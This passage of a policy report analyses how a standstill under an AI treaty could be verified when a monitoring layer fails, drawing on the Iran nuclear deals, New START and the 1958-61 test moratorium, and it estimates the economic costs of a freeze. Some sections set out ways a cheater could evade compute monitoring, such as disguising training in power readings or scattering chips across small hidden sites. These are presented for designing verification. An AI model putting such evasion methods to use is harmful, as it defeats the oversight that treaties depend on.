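Negotiators faced similar drafting problems in Geneva in November 2013, when Iran reached an interim deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The four-page text, E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), took effect on 20 January 2014. It was to last six months, renewable by mutual consent, while the parties negotiated a final agreement.

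Most of the freeze concerned enrichment, in which centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Typical power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less. Uranium already at 20 percent takes much less further work to bring to weapons grade.

| Item | What stopped | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrichment level | Enrichment above 5 percent | Enrichment up to 5 percent |
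| Uranium gas near 20 percent | Iran had to dilute half and convert the rest to oxide | Use of the oxide as research reactor fuel |
| Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants | Adding centrifuges, or starting idle ones | Running active centrifuges, and replacing them with the same type |
| Centrifuge production | Building up a stockpile | Replacing damaged machines |
| Unfinished reactor at Arak | Fueling it, making or testing fuel, installing the remaining components | Any other building work, which the text did not mention |
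| Research | Reprocessing of spent fuel | "Current" enrichment research under inspection |

The limit on centrifuge production is worth copying. Without it, Iran could have stockpiled centrifuges for six months and installed them all once the freeze ended. An AI standstill that stops chip installation but not chip production would allow the same kind of stockpiling.

The deal let Iran keep enriching uranium to 5 percent provided that its stock of the enriched gas was no larger at the end of the six months than at the beginning, according to a White House fact sheet kept by The American Presidency Project. *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that Iran produced 4,293 kg of this gas between January 2014 and the end of June 2015 but fed slightly more into a plant that converted it to oxide. Its stock at the end of June was 7,537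 kg, just below the starting level of 7,560 kg. The IAEA, which verified the freeze, noted that only 260 kg of uranium had emerged from the plant as finished powder, although the gas fed into it contained roughly 2,900 kg. Iran's compliance therefore depended on no longer counting material once it entered the plant. Checking the stock only at the end worked for uranium gas, but a check like that would be useless for training runs, because a developer could finish a forbidden run mid-period and have every chip idle by the last day.

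#### Payment by instalments

In return, the six powers and the European Union suspended some sanctions, including those on petrochemicals, gold and car manufacturing, and agreed not to impose new nuclear-related ones. They also released $4.2 billion of Iran's restricted funds in eight instalments, according to *White House* (2014), a government statement republished by the United States Institute of Peace. Six payments of $550 million fell on 1 February, 7 March, 10 April, 14 May, 17 June and 20 July, the last day of the agreed period. Two more, of $450 million each, were due on 1 March and 15 April if inspectors confirmed that Iran had diluted half of the promised gas for the first payment and all of it for the second. The whole schedule depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments. The total relief was worth $6 billion to $7 billion, while about $100 billion of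 Iran's foreign reserves stayed blocked or restricted.

Iran met both dilution deadlines, and the powers released every instalment. However, according to the Arms Control Association's *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action at a Glance*, some of the money was reportedly hard to transfer to Iranian banks.

#### Six months became two years

The parties extended the deal six times. In July 2014 they added four months, to 24 November, and released another $2.8 billion. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), a US government text, explains that this was the original sum prorated for four months. Iran in turn agreed to make 25 kg of its 20 percent oxide into reactor fuel and to dilute its least enriched uranium to the natural level. The second extension ran to 30 June 2015, with $700 million released each month, and Iran accepted twice as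 many visits to its centrifuge production sites, some without notice. By the end of June 2015, the released funds totaled about $11.9 billion.

Then the extensions became very short. As the talks overran, the parties moved the end date to 7 July, then 10 July, then 13 July, Rowe reported in the American Bankers Association's journal. Guidance from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2015), required businesses to complete any permitted transaction before the relief expired, so for a while they could plan only days ahead. On 14 July the parties reached a final agreement and extended the interim relief until that agreement took effect, according to Iran Watch (2015). The parties told the IAEA on 19 January 2016 that the interim deal was over, almost exactly two years after it began.

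#### What inspectors found

Inspectors gained access to Natanz and Fordow daily instead of every week or two, and to Arak monthly instead of roughly quarterly. The IAEA issued 23 reports on the freeze. The last, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), confirmed that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5 percent at any declared facility and had made no "further advances" at Natanz, Fordow or Arak.

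The worst dispute over the freeze began in November 2014, when the IAEA reported that Iran had been intermittently feeding uranium gas into an advanced centrifuge called the IR-5. The deal allowed Iran to "continue" its current research. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on IR-5 Centrifuge Issue*, the United States took this to mean research was frozen at its November 2013 level, which would rule out new experiments. A Belfer Center news brief noted that the Institute thought Iran might have violated the deal, while the Arms Control Association saw no violation. Iran agreed to stop, and the extension later that month replaced the vague "continue" with specific limits. It barred Iran, the Arms Control Association reports, from feeding gas into the IR-5, testing linked IR-6 machines with gas, and installing the IR-8 at the Natanz pilot plant.

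#### Where the comparison fails

Iran's 2013 nuclear freeze is a good model for drafting an AI standstill, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one would hold. Only Iran froze a technology, and it received sanctions relief in return. In an AI standstill, every party would freeze and no outsider would compensate them. The 2013 deal also increased inspection, whereas an AI standstill would begin because some inspection had stopped working.

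Speed and reversibility differ too. Inspectors who visited Natanz daily had a good chance of noticing a new row of centrifuges before it produced much. A data center with 100,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP between breakfast and lunch. Iran could dilute its 20 percent uranium while inspectors measured it, but nobody can confirm that a developer has deleted the last copy of a model. And the IAEA already knew the main enrichment sites well, while an AI register would be new and its smallest entries doubtful. (Hidden sites are a problem in both cases.)

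### Runs under way and training that looks like use

A standstill could stop training runs already under way, let them finish, or let them continue up to a limit. Under the MIRI draft, the choice would rarely matter at big sites, because 10,000 H100s can complete the largest training run it allows in little more than a day. Under a looser treaty with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need 117 days, and a rule that let existing runs finish could exempt the world's most important run from the entire standstill. Such a rule would also encourage developers to start runs early.

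A developer can stop a training run without losing the work, because training software normally saves the state of the model at intervals, in files called checkpoints, and the run can resume from the latest one. The draft already requires parties to hand over checkpoints on request. During a standstill, the developer could save a checkpoint, give inspectors a digital fingerprint of it and leave it sealed until the restart. Pausing runs this way seems the better default, with an exception for runs that inspectors can still monitor through a verification layer unaffected by the defect.

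In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers train it on the attempts that score well. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of the computation consists of running the model, so from outside it can resemble a permitted service. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training but doesn't specify whether the practice attempts count toward the FLOP total. If they make up 80 percent of the computation and don't count, a developer could do five times as much computation as the threshold appears to allow. A standstill should count them. It could also forbid changes to any model in service and require checks of each model's fingerprint against the one on file, although these would catch only changes to the copies that inspectors can see.

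Algorithm research is harder still to freeze by counting chips, because useful experiments may need only a few. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two months of research would make the same chips about 20 percent more effective, which is tolerable in a short freeze, but two years would make them nine times as effective. Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation 7.2-fold by itself. If AI systems do much of the research, progress may also be faster than the threefold average.

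The draft restricts some of this research permanently, and a standstill could leave those limits unchanged. Adding a duty to "continue current research only" would lead to disputes like the one over Iran's IR-5 centrifuge, but in thousands of laboratories. If the parties want to restrict more research, they should name specific experiments, such as tests of training across distant data centers, and accept that the list will be incomplete.

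### Exemptions

The MIRI draft lets the technical body authorize exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. Some may permit supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP. These exceptions are meant for periods when verification works, so a standstill would need a narrower set.

The Iran deal shows how to keep an exemption narrow. It set up a payment channel through specified banks for food, medicine and medical expenses, and it licensed spare parts for the safety of civil aircraft. An AI equivalent could name the hospital or emergency service, the model it runs and the chips it needs. The number of chips matters more than who uses them, because an exempt cluster of 500 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 60 days, well over the level the draft permanently bans. A cluster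 of fewer than about 195 H100s couldn't reach that level in that time if its owner kept it disconnected from others. Public services with larger clusters would need inspectors on site or a bandwidth limit.

Safety tests on existing models should have an exemption similar to the one in Anthropic's 14-day wait. Training new models for safety research is different, because the same run can also make a model more capable. The engineers repairing the broken verification layer also need an exemption, because they have to run some of the frozen chips to find out whether their fix works. Without it, they could be unable to complete the repair needed to end the standstill.

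## Checking the freeze while a layer is down

Inspectors can verify a shutdown mostly with electricity meters, because they only have to confirm that the chips are off. They don't have to find out what running chips are computing, as they would under an ordinary limit on training.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to do the harder job with a power meter alone. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication with each other, so a data center's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Their software follows that rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective, varying the work in each step wildly, hid training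 in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows but in only 13 percent of runs watched for a whole day. In small-scale tests, it also required two to almost four times as much computation. These results are encouraging, but none of the readings came from a real data center, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the alarm. Scher and Thiergart expected that a determined state's computing would be difficult to classify from its power draw.

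### Off, disconnected or absent

A power meter is much more useful at a site that is supposed to be off than at one that is running. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the load of 16 H100s at about 26 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 160 megawatts. A billing meter with an error of 0.5 percent, a common accuracy class, could miss 0.8 megawatts there, which is the draw of about 500 chips. In 90 days they could perform 3.8 × 10^24 operations, almost four times the largest training run that the MIRI draft allows. A forbidden run could therefore fit within the meter's margin of error while the site is busy, but the same 0.8 megawatts would stand out at a site that is supposed to be off, where the meter should read close to zero.

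An operator could bypass the meter with a generator or a hidden cable, so inspectors should measure heat as well. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses leaves the building as heat, whatever its source.

Only a shutdown has this advantage. If a standstill bans new training but lets chatbots keep running on the same chips, inspectors still have to tell training from ordinary use, with one fewer verification layer. This is a reason to switch off the chips affected by a defect even when a ban on training would be cheaper.

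Disconnection is a partial alternative. Unplugging a data center from the internet doesn't prevent the chips inside from training a model together, so technicians would have to remove the cables between groups of chips too. Inspectors can easily see that a cable is missing, and a small hidden leak does little harm. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters through a leak of 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. At that rate, about 7 percent of the model would leak during a 90-day freeze.

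To check a freeze on installation, inspectors compare the serial numbers in the racks with the register and put cameras at the doors to confirm that no chips come or go. Scher and Thiergart consider such inspections possible immediately, given access. Inspectors can open a random sample of servers rather than all of them. If one server in a hundred differs from the register, a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

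With seals, inspectors don't have to stand beside idle servers for three months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, warns that no seal is likely to be fully tamper-proof against a highly capable state in the near future, and that guards, cameras or sensors should also watch the hardware. Attackers can practice on copies of the seals in secret. But breaking a server's seal gains them nothing until they switch the server on, which raises the power and heat readings.

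### What still works after each failure

| Method | If chip attestation fails | If network taps fail | If inspectors lose access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power and heat readings | Work | Work | Work if the meters still transmit |
| Cut network links | Work | Work | Nobody can check for new cables |
| Seals | Work | Work | Damage comes to light only later |
| Cameras | Work | Work | Keep recording, but the host may withhold the footage |
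| Chip counts | Work if done by hand | Work | Go out of date |
| Resident inspectors | Work | Work | Unavailable |
| Satellites | Work for large sites | Work for large sites | Work for large sites |
| Whistleblowers | Work | Work | Work if they can reach someone outside |

A failure of attestation is the easiest to manage, because none of these methods relies on a chip's reports about itself. The exception is a cryptographic break, which would also let an operator forge the signed data from remote meters and cameras. Inspectors would then have to read the meters on site until engineers replaced the keys.

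If the network taps fail, the simplest response is to unplug the links they were monitoring. An operator who refuses has to rely on the remaining layers to show that the traffic is harmless.

Losing inspection access is much worse. Satellites still work well for checking a construction freeze, and they need no permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee contradicted some company announcements. But a satellite image can't show whether a truck leaving the site carries chips. To keep checking that hardware is off, the parties would need to have installed remote meters and cameras, with their own power and communications, before inspectors lost access.

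Equipment also breaks during a freeze. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a mismatch in the data could come from cheating, a random hardware error or faulty software. Monitoring deters cheaters less if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if every malfunction counts as cheating. The draft proposes a procedure, agreed beforehand, that requires more and more disclosure until the cause is clear. This should be fairly quick during a shutdown, since a visitor can see whether a building is really idle when its meter registers nothing.

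### How large a site can stay hidden

Seals, meters and chip counts help only at sites that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten arrive at a similar figure. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. In the test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They think deliberately hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't rule it out. They also estimate that a thorough search of ownership records would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips unaccounted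 for.

The number of chips that can run within a 10-megawatt limit is also rising. By Parshall's figures, one of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers needs about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 10 megawatts could power about 15,000 H100-equivalents. Public tracking is even less complete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Intelligence agencies presumably know more.

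Parshall's method uses data from the electricity grid to find clusters of as few as 16 chips. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 20 American homes, and they use it day and night, whereas most businesses use much less after closing. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly constant load. Utilities already search for hidden loads this way. In British Columbia, the power company compared readings along its lines with customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by over 80 percent. Many of those growers were using about as much electricity as 16 H100s.

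Someone could still hide chips behind the meter of a factory that uses far more power. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites large enough to conceal 16 H100s. The method also assumes trustworthy grid data, which is a bigger weakness for a treaty. That assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a cheating company, but a cheating government can falsify its own utilities' records, and then its rivals are back to a limit of roughly 10,000 chips.

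### What a cheater could gain

The formula for the size of a training run also gives the most computation a hidden site could do during a freeze. A site with 10,000 H100s, each capable of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 50 percent utilization. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the site could carry out about 19 runs of that size, or one much larger run.

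| Hidden H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of the draft's 10^24 limit | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 0.8 | Low without reliable grid data |
| 1,000 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 8 | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 77 | Good, unless the owner conceals the site |
| 100,000 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 770 | High, though not certain |

The gain grows in proportion to the length of the freeze, so a year-long freeze would allow about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the 10,000-chip site, or half that at 16-bit precision.

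These totals overstate the damage done by a broken layer. A hidden site never had inspectors, network taps or reliable attestation, so a flaw in attestation doesn't make it any harder to find. The flaw helps cheaters at declared sites, where a shutdown would stop them. The owner of a hidden site now has rivals who are standing still and, if inspection access is the broken layer, no longer has to fear a challenge inspection.

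A cheater could spread the chips over many small sites, but a short freeze makes this harder. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s, or 813 groups of 16. If inspectors visited Parshall's 235,000 possible hosts at random and recognized every group they saw, they would need about 860 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take only 82 groups, and inspectors would need about 8,400 visits. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take nine groups, and inspectors would need about 67,000 visits. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, or 7,400 in 90 days. Inspections on that scale could therefore catch the largest run, would have a reasonable chance of catching the middle one and would probably miss the smallest, which is just big enough to break the draft's limit.

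The cheater's own staff could also expose it. Parshall expects each group of 16 chips to need about one repair visit a year, which means around 200 visits to 813 sites during the freeze. Electricians and building managers might also notice something. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee silence in a network of tens of thousands of sites. A small, loyal team might be able to keep nine sites secret.

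How much detection is enough depends on what the cheater stands to win. In the rule that Parshall uses, cheating doesn't pay if

probability of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating is worth twice the penalty, the probability of detection has to exceed 67 percent to deter it, or 90 percent if the gain is worth nine times the penalty. A government that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive advantage might cheat even if detection were almost certain.

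### Iran's cameras, 2021 to 2026

On 23 February 2021 Iran, which wanted the United States to lift sanctions, stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. Two days earlier, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, had negotiated a stopgap in Tehran. The agency's cameras would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the footage, handing it over if the United States lifted sanctions and erasing it if not. The two sides extended the arrangement to 24 June. In September Iran agreed that technicians could service the cameras and replace their memory cards, which stayed in Iran under seal.

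Gaps soon appeared. In June 2021, sabotage damaged a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran took down the agency's four cameras there. One had been destroyed, and Iran never provided its recording. The agency installed new cameras only after a deal in December. In June 2022, the IAEA's board criticized Iran for not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment.

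Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made and still had. It had also lost this record for heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It said it could not restore the record, and that any new baseline would be uncertain even if the equipment were reinstalled.

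The position became far worse after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation by law the next month, and another war began in February 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026. They had also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reported that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also lacks information about Iran's highly enriched uranium.

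Iran blames the attacks. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of more strikes, but that it intended to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

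The first year is the most useful part of this story for an AI treaty, because the cameras kept working but Iran held the footage and could bargain with it, so the recordings never helped the inspectors. Data center footage and meter readings should go to a third country as they come in, or into storage that neither side can open or destroy alone. In other ways Iran is a poor comparison. It deliberately reduced monitoring while expanding its program, and began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, which was close to the opposite of a standstill. Lost chip counts might be easier to rebuild than lost centrifuge counts, because a few factories make nearly all AI chips and keep sales records, while Iran built its own centrifuges. Lost training records would be harder to replace, because inspectors who get back into an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium, but they can't tell from idle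 chips what those chips computed last year.

### New START without inspectors, 2020 to 2026

The United States and Russia went almost six years without inspecting each other's long-range nuclear forces. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year. After the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020, the two governments failed to agree on how to restart them, and in August 2022 Russia barred them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but Russia promised to stay within the limits. It stopped supplying data on its forces, and the United States then withheld its own. In their last full exchange, in September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 warheads and the United States 1,420.

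American confidence in Russia's compliance declined, though not dramatically. In its report for 2022, the State Department judged that Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of that year. In its report for 2024, it judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. In both reports, the department had high confidence that Russia hadn't gone far over the limits. The United States can count missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, which inspectors used to check on site.

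In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer depended on Washington not upsetting the nuclear balance, for instance by preparing to put missile interceptors in space (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Trump at first called the offer a good idea, but the United States had sent no formal reply by 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty and called the old one "grossly violated", which the Cyprus Mail took to refer to the halt in inspections.

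It is unclear what replaced it. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia's foreign minister had said on 11 February that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

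An optimist can point out that the limits roughly held through a pandemic, a major war and the suspension of the treaty. Neither side rapidly added large numbers of warheads, and both had satellites that would probably have revealed such a buildup. On this reading, restraint can continue after inspections stop if each side prefers the limits to a race and can see the other's largest weapons.

On a pessimistic view, confidence in compliance declines while verification is degraded. By 2024 the United States could no longer say whether Russia was keeping to New START's warhead limit, and in 2026 the lack of inspections gave Trump a reason not to extend the limit. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) doubt that an informal deal without definitions or verification restrains anyone. Their example is Oreshnik, a Russian missile that Moscow can classify as long-range or intermediate-range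 as it suits.

The optimist seems right about behavior up to 2024, and the pessimist seems right about what the two governments could prove. It is less clear whether inspections would have saved the treaty, because Washington also objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China's growing arsenal.

Both countries could tolerate this uncertainty because, according to experts cited by the Cyprus Mail, each would take up to a couple of years to deploy hundreds more warheads even without limits. A yearly judgment that nobody had cheated on a large scale would come far too late for an AI freeze, which a large hidden site could break in little more than a day.

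## What a standstill costs parties that comply

A standstill harms a compliant party, meaning a state that observes both the standstill and the treaty's ordinary limits, even when nobody cheats. Its chips lose value while they sit idle or in crates, and its companies still owe interest on the money they borrowed to buy them. Products and research arrive late. In a long standstill, engineers leave or lose practice, and a cheater or a country outside the treaty may gain an advantage that the compliant party can't reverse.

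Scher and colleagues concede that their MIRI draft would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead. They think this is justified to avoid a race to superintelligence. But companies could anticipate a permanent treaty and adjust before it took effect, whereas a standstill could begin the day after someone publishes a flaw in a chip.

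### One idle gigawatt

For a data center that a freeze has stopped,

daily cost = capital cost ÷ service life in days + standing costs + lost margin

Standing costs, such as interest, staff, maintenance and property tax, continue while the power is off. Lost margin is the profit that would have remained after all costs, including the chips' loss of value. This definition avoids counting the same dollar of revenue twice.

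Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, with roughly $28 billion going to chips and other computing equipment and $13 billion to buildings and power supply. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and the buildings 20. Suppose also that the owner has borrowed 40 percent of the cost at 6 percent interest, spends $300 million a year on upkeep, and would earn a 20 percent profit on its total costs. The table compares a full power-off with a growth freeze that begins when half the site's chips are running and the rest are still in storage.

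| Daily cost | Full power-off | Growth freeze, half the chips in storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment losing value | $15.3 million | $7.7 million |
| Buildings and power supply | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Interest | $2.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Staff, upkeep and taxes | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Lost margin | $4.4 million | $2.2 million |
| Total | $25.0 million | $12.5 million |

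Over 60 days, the power-off costs $1.5 billion and the growth freeze costs half as much. Switching the site off saves little, because electricity costs only about $1.4 million a day at the price and utilization that Epoch AI uses.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimates that a slightly larger site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $23 million a day. The annual figure rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Newer hardware is also more expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reported an estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt from the manufacturer Foxconn. In October, *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026), from the Russian trade outlet ServerNews, gave a range of $49 million to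 $57 million per megawatt. At the October range, and under the same assumptions, a power-off would cost $30 million to $34 million a day.

In a general freeze, the loss on chips may be smaller than this. Chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive, so if nobody is allowed to install better ones, the old ones keep earning revenue for longer.

Across the industry, a growth freeze is much cheaper than a power-off. Van Nieuwerburgh expects five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that buys hardware, about $88 billion of hardware would arrive during a 60-day freeze and wait 30 days on average. At the rates in the table, the delay would cost about $2.4 billion, roughly as much as powering off 1.5 gigawatts for 60 days. This estimate assumes the companies can install the whole backlog as soon as the freeze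 ends. If they can't, later deliveries also wait and the cost keeps rising.

These figures also help estimate C in the rule that a freeze is worthwhile when p × H > C. Powering off data centers for a month costs about $750 million per gigawatt, so the $5 billion monthly cost in the earlier example corresponds to idling nearly seven gigawatts.

### Debt and a freeze with no end date

In 2026, those five companies are set to invest more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they have to raise more of the money from outside. The Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability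 Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread.

Borrowing is heaviest where a construction freeze would do the most harm. In an earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh reported that debt often pays for 70 to 80 percent of the buildings and power supply. A developer that borrowed 75 percent of the $13 billion for a one-gigawatt site at 6 percent would owe $96 million in interest for a 60-day delay, or 3 percent of its own stake. If the freeze lasted two years, as Iran's did, the interest would equal 36 percent of that stake before the site earned anything.

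A lender can cope with a two-month delay by adding the interest to the loan. But if nobody knows when the freeze will end, the lender can't tell a late borrower from an insolvent one, and it may stop lending even to builders the freeze doesn't affect. Where outside investors own a project, as with the 80 percent of the two-gigawatt Hyperion project that Meta sold, the lease determines who bears the loss. The tenant bears it if the lease requires rent during a freeze; otherwise, the investors and their lenders do. Most contracts presumably don't mention a treaty standstill, so courts would have to decide, probably long after the freeze was over.

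A short freeze might cause fairly little disruption in financial markets. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and the Bank of England saw no significant effect on broader markets. But a long power-off would also cut off the income that services the debt. A treaty could reduce the uncertainty by setting a maximum length for the first freeze and fixed dates for deciding on any extension.

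### Who bears the most

A rule that treats every country equally can still burden some much more than others. Suppose the leading country is adding ten gigawatts of AI capacity a year and the second-place country is adding two. A 60-day growth freeze delays 1.6 gigawatts in the leading country and 0.3 in the second, and keeps the gap between them from widening by 1.3. On spending alone, the United States would bear the largest share of the burden, since Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment find that the country dominates a worldwide buildout of almost $1 trillion this year.

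The leader may also have more at stake than money. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a large lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, a follower may welcome monitoring while the leader has no incentive to accept it. The same reasoning applies to a standstill, and it suggests the follower has a motive to prolong the repair of verification. The objection seems weaker for a short freeze that both sides observe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. When both countries stop, most of that gap remains, although the follower can still narrow it by running small experiments and studying the leader's published models.

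Countries outside the treaty keep developing AI during a standstill. Scher and colleagues put the next closest competitor a couple of years behind the United States and China. A 60-day standstill would use up about a twelfth of that lead, and a one-year standstill about half.

How much a standstill costs chip exporters depends on how the treaty is drafted. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and South Korea supplies most of their memory. If the treaty requires buyers to accept deliveries into sealed storage, the exporters still get paid and the buyers bear the loss. If it halts production instead, the manufacturers bear the loss, and their expensive equipment ages even when idle.

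Countries that only buy AI services would pay somewhat higher prices in a growth freeze but lose almost nothing else. A power-off could hurt them badly, because their hospitals and businesses would lose services that run on someone else's chips. The MIRI plan would attract such countries partly by offering access to AI infrastructure, and a power-off they had no vote on could take that benefit away.

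### Whether a pause leads to a faster jump

Opponents of pauses argue that chips and training methods keep improving while large training runs are on hold, so the first runs afterwards are a bigger and more dangerous step. The step grows with the length of the freeze. If computing capacity doubles every six months and better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, as the earlier estimates assume, developers could start with 1.5 times as much effective computation after 60 days, 12 times as much after one year, and 144 times as much after two years.

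But developers would also have made these gains without a pause. The restart returns them to the old trend at most, and probably leaves them below it, because they learn things from large runs that they don't learn from small ones, and lost revenue slows their chip purchases. Freezing chip installation as well removes the hardware part of the step, which leaves a factor of three after one year if algorithm research continues at full speed.

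Part of the concern remains despite this reply, because a developer that skips several intermediate models has fewer chances to notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak. This seems a good reason to limit how much larger the first training runs after a long freeze may be, but a weak objection to a two-month freeze.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In the late 1950s the nuclear powers stopped testing before they had agreed how to check each other. The Soviet Union announced a one-sided halt at the end of March 1958. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts would be enough to detect any air explosion of one kiloton or more, and nine out of ten underground explosions of at least five kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes their report as ambiguous about who would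 staff the posts and who would decide on inspections. On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

Negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. All three countries hurried through tests in the weeks beforehand, and the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November.

The talks then stalled over verification. Moscow wanted an effective veto over inspections, and new American data wrongly suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Washington extended its pause to the end of 1959. On 29 December it announced that the formal commitment would end but promised not to test without public notice, as Sonicbomb's *Operation Nougat* describes. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test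 unless the West did. The moratorium therefore rested on little more than two public statements for its last 20 months. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing. It exploded the first bomb the next day, ending a pause that had lasted 34 months, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, a pace that suggested long preparation. Kennedy announced in *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the United States was recalling its negotiator from Geneva.

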